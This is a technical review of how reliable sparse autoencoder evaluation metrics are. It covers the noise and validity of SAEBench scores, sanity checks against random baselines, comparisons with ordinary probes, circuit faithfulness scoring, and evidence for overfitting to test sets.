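Chanin audited the main quality metrics in SAEBench and advises researchers to avoid two of them. Most of the others are too noisy to tell similar SAEs apart. On some of them, SAEs with partly random dictionaries score nearly as well as normal ones.

None of these results measures adaptive overfitting, and no paper seems to measure it for interpretability methods. The audits do show how much noise in the scores could influence what a researcher selects, and which misleading scores would recur on a new test set of the same kind.

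### The audited metrics

The audit covers six metrics:

- Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a probe that may use only the few dictionary directions most closely related to a concept, such as a profession.
- Sae-probes, a later addition to SAEBench, does the same with 113 datasets instead of five. It also uses cross-validation to choose the probe's regularisation, a penalty on large weights.
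- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes the directions most closely related to an unwanted cue, such as gender in a probe for profession, and measures how much of the accuracy lost to that cue the probe regains.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a separate probe for each of several classes, such as four professions. It deletes the directions that matter most to one probe and measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others.
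- Automated interpretability has one language model describe what activates a direction, and another predict from the description which new texts will activate it.
- RAVEL tests whether an edit changes one fact without disturbing related ones.

SCR and TPP can delete anywhere from 2 to 500 directions. The standard setting is 10.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin took one public SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B and scored it five times on each metric with different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any difference between the five scores is reseed noise. If a researcher scores two SAEs once each, the difference between them is reliable at the 95% level only if it exceeds

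$$|\Delta|^* = t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

where s is the standard deviation of the five scores. The √2 is there because both SAEs' scores are noisy. The multiplier t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Metric | Directions used or deleted | Average score | Noise, as a share of the average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
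| Sae-probes | 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing | 5 | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

TPP is even noisier at its standard setting of 10 deleted directions, where its average score is 0.025 and the noise is 39% of that. By the same formula, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04 to be distinguishable, which is more than the average score. Three other public SAEs gave a broadly similar pattern.

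A researcher can use this noise to report a higher score without changing the SAE. If she runs TPP with 50 deleted directions on five seeds and reports the best result, that result will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. She would report about 0.118 instead of 0.094, which is about a quarter higher. Doing the same with sae-probes and five directions would raise the score from 0.800 to about 0.802.

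RAVEL's average score has almost no noise, but its two components, changing the intended fact and preserving the others, have noise of 2.8% and 2.5%. The components evidently tend to vary in opposite directions, so their errors cancel in the average. A researcher who reported only one component would have much more opportunity to select a score that was high by chance.

Averaging over seeds helps. By Chanin's formula, three runs of each SAE lower the threshold from 3.9 standard deviations to about 2.3. (The paper gives 1.6, which leaves out the correction for having so few runs.)

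### Telling similar SAEs apart

New SAE designs often differ from old ones in a single detail, so a useful metric has to detect small differences. To test whether metrics can do this, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differ only in how many dictionary sizes the training procedure samples at each step. Each variant was trained with three random seeds, and each run had nine checkpoints after a warm-up period, giving 108 scores per metric at each setting.

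The audit then splits the variance of those scores into parts and asks how much comes from the choice of variant:

$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

V_variant is the variance between the variants' average scores, V_seed is the variance between training runs of the same variant, and V_checkpoint is the variance within a single run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

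| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Sae-probes, 1 direction | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP, 10 directions | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, 10 directions | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, 1 direction | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

When each setting is counted separately, only 7 of 34 metrics had a share above 0.20, and those seven cover only about four distinct properties. Three measure reconstruction in slightly different ways, and two are versions of sae-probes. The other two are RAVEL and the fraction of dictionary directions that ever become active.

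For nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, each of the three training seeds gave a different best variant. Chanin acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the winners were random, all three seeds would give different winners 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 metrics. For another nine metrics, the same variant won with every seed, compared with about two expected by chance.

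The four variants may also be nearly equal in quality, in which case a good metric should show little difference between them. The small differences would then not be a flaw in the metrics, but a researcher would still be wrong to declare a winner, because its entire lead would be due to chance.

The metrics distinguished SAEs better when the SAEs differed more. Chanin trained four SAEs, covering two designs and two sparsity levels, on 1.5 billion tokens each. The spread between their scores was five to seven times the noise between checkpoints for sae-probes, about four times for sparse probing with one direction, and 1.8 times for automated interpretability.

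TPP and SCR are the two metrics whose scores can fall as an SAE trains. With 50 or more deleted directions, TPP fell for all four of these SAEs. SCR fell for two of them even at its standard setting. Longer training could make an SAE worse at this particular task, so a falling score doesn't prove that the metric is wrong. Settling the question requires knowing what the right dictionary is.

### Synthetic data with known answers

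Chanin used an artificial stand-in for a language model, in which every activation is a sum of a few directions from a known list of 16,384. Some of these features occur often and some rarely, and some can occur only together with a parent feature. The test had four steps:

1. Train 35 SAEs on the artificial activations, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. Each SAE has 4,096 directions, so it should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.
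2. Pair each SAE direction with a different true direction and average their cosine similarities. A perfect dictionary scores 1. This is the SAE's true quality.
3. Score every SAE on synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between each metric and true quality.

The table shows the correlations. Probing used 1, 4 or 16 directions, while TPP and SCR deleted 10, 100 or 500.

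| Metric | Fewest directions | Middle setting | Most directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP on rare features outside the SAE's range | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 35 SAEs, chance would typically produce correlations of up to about 0.17 in either direction, so TPP at its standard setting of 10 is indistinguishable from a metric unrelated to quality. TPP also correlated better on features that the SAEs were not expected to learn, which suggests it depends on something other than how well the dictionary matches.

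The results for SCR are more mixed. At its standard setting, its correlation of +0.65 is about as good as probing's. But when Chanin scored a perfect dictionary, built from the true directions, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two directions for the unwanted cue, so deleting ten also removes features the probe needs. With 500 directions deleted, better SAEs tended to score lower.

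To check whether this result was stable, Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the synthetic model. SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, and Chanin treats this variation as a further failure. But each correlation comes from only five SAEs, and chance alone typically produces correlations of around 0.5, positive or negative, in a sample that small.

Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this test could not cover them.

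### Probing on 113 datasets

Sae-probes was the most reliable metric in the audit. Its score varies little when the seed changes and rises steadily during training, and it was the only probing metric that clearly separated the four Matryoshka variants. Chanin attributes this reliability to its 113 datasets and cross-validated regularisation. Its noise across seeds is about a ninth of that of ordinary sparse probing when both use one direction, but only about a third lower when they use five.

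The synthetic test used its own probing tasks, so it supports sparse probing in general more than sae-probes in particular. Probing scores can also reach their ceiling while SAEs still differ in quality. With 16 directions, almost every trained SAE in the test scored above 0.99 on single features, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

An SAE's encoder computes how active each direction is, and its decoder stores the directions. Chanin also tested a real SAE after shuffling its decoder, so that each activation went with the wrong direction. This ruins the SAE as a description of the model, yet sparse probing fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and sae-probes and automated interpretability stayed at 0.881 and 0.790, because all three use only the encoder's output. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR from 0.21 to about zero. The most reliable metric therefore can't detect this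 damage, although one of the metrics that Chanin rejects can.

### Partly random SAEs

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how well an SAE can score without learning much. They trained normal SAEs and three restricted versions on 500 million tokens. The first version keeps the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and the second does the same with the encoder's weights. The third, called "soft-frozen", lets the decoder's directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

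These are average scores over three seeds for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing is the RAVEL test.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, 1 direction | Probing, 5 directions | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

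The soft-frozen sparse autoencoder scored about 0.88 on automated interpretability and the normal one scored 0.90, based on 200 directions from a single run of each.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their restricted baselines match fully trained SAEs. The fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing with one direction and 20 of 30 on editing. The main comparison also uses whichever baseline did best on each metric, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Choosing the best of several noisy baselines inflates the baseline score, just as choosing the best SAE inflates the SAE score.

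The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. Let w₀ be a direction's starting point and f some true feature at right angles to it. The rule allows the direction

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a lot about real features. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31, editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

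Editing scores on the other two layers tested provide little evidence about the dictionaries. Every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53. A method that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact and would always preserve the others.

The result for probing is more convincing. An SAE with a random decoder or encoder still gets most of the normal score. Korznikov and colleagues argue that among tens of thousands of directions, some will correlate with almost any concept. Chanin similarly found that an SAE with entirely random weights scored 0.74 on sparse probing, compared with 0.86 for a trained one. Random SAEs would score just as high on new test questions, because the correlations are real properties of the activations. A reader who sees only the 0.74 could easily mistake it for evidence of a useful dictionary.

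Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining 67% of the variance. The features could be recovered in that setting, but reconstruction quality did not show which SAEs had recovered them. Reconstruction error was among the few metrics in Chanin's audit that clearly separated similar SAEs, so a metric can be precise and still be a poor guide to what a dictionary has learned.

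They present this as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the restricted versions and report the gap on each metric.

### Ordinary classifiers as a baseline

A high probing score also means little if a simpler method does better. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected the 113 datasets on which sae-probes is based. Each contains texts labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The researchers trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on activations from Gemma-2-9B. They also trained probes on the 16 or 128 most relevant SAE directions.

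They then imagined two practitioners, one limited to the ordinary methods and one who could also use SAE probes. For each dataset, each practitioner picked the method with the best validation score and used it on the test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner with SAE probes chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average test score was slightly lower than the other's. Access to SAE probes also didn't improve the average score when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When some labels were wrong or the test data had shifted, logistic regression beat a single SAE probe on average.

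The design guards against selection on the test data, but Kantamneni and colleagues used test scores to choose the SAEs to include, which should favour SAEs a little. They also worked at the layer where the ordinary methods did best, which should favour those methods.

Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this dataset may be one of the few on which SAE probes do better, or that the baseline may have been too weak, and they tested the second explanation. When both kinds of probe saw only the last token of each text, SAE probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. When only the SAE probes could use the whole text, the figure rose to 19.6%. Once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too, it fell to 8.7%. (Kantamneni and colleagues report using 60 datasets for this comparison, but the percentages fit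 1, 9 and 4 out of 46.) Letting SAE probes use more of the text than the baseline can therefore create an apparent advantage, much as unequal tuning did in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment.

SAEs may still be useful outside probing, which starts with a concept that someone has already labelled. Researchers often use SAEs to look for concepts nobody has thought of. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE directions to find wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, although logistic regression also found them.

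### Invalid scores for circuits

Metric validity is a problem for circuits too. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. The paper scored faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. It then checked how often the circuit gave the right answer on 100 other prompts, which for most tasks meant the full model's answer. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the more faithful circuit did worse on this check in 13% to 24% of pairs.

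Some of these reversals must be chance, because scores from 100 prompts are noisy, but others are too large to be chance. The researchers also made circuits by randomly swapping components in known ones, and measured their faithfulness after setting everything outside the circuit to zero. On a task about comparing years, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 53% of pairs, and it did 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

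Their explanation is that overwriting the rest of the network also changes the circuit's inputs. A circuit can then score well because it performs well on the altered inputs, even if it describes the intact model poorly. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected reversals. The check on the other prompts is also imperfect, since it overwrites components too, using values from other prompts. Still, scoring faithfulness the same way on new prompts would not fix the problem of altered inputs.

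### The search for direct evidence

No paper seems to have applied Recht and colleagues' comparison of old and new test data to interpretability methods, but two published comparisons come close.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on their 113 datasets. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so progress on older metrics did not clearly carry over to probing. This can't be read as adaptive overfitting, because much of the earlier work aimed at better reconstruction, and those gains may have been real but irrelevant to probing. There are also no scores for the same designs on an older probing test set to compare with.

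The other comparison comes from the 2025 contest based on MIB. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* gives CPR scores, where higher is better, on public and private test data for three ensemble methods and an existing baseline. Each score is an average over three combinations of task and model.

| Method | Public | Private | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing baseline | 1.55 | 1.59 | +0.04 |
| Sequential ensemble | 1.61 | 1.75 | +0.14 |
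| Parallel ensemble | 1.63 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 1.76 | 1.83 | +0.07 |

Two of the team's three methods scored higher on the private data, where overfitting should have lowered the scores, and the third method's score fell by 0.04. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison did not test for overfitting. The team tuned its slowest component on separate validation data, using Bayesian optimisation over about 17,500 possible combinations of settings. Any inflation from that search would appear in the validation scores, which the paper doesn't report.

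The new names and objects in the private IOI sentences could also hide a small inflation. On the 50 multiple-choice questions, one ensemble's score rose by 0.17 and another's fell by 0.20. The team copied the public baseline scores from Mueller and colleagues and warns that it could not reproduce them exactly. Arad and colleagues list the same three baseline scores (1.85, 1.63 and 1.16) as private results, so one of the two papers may have mislabelled them.
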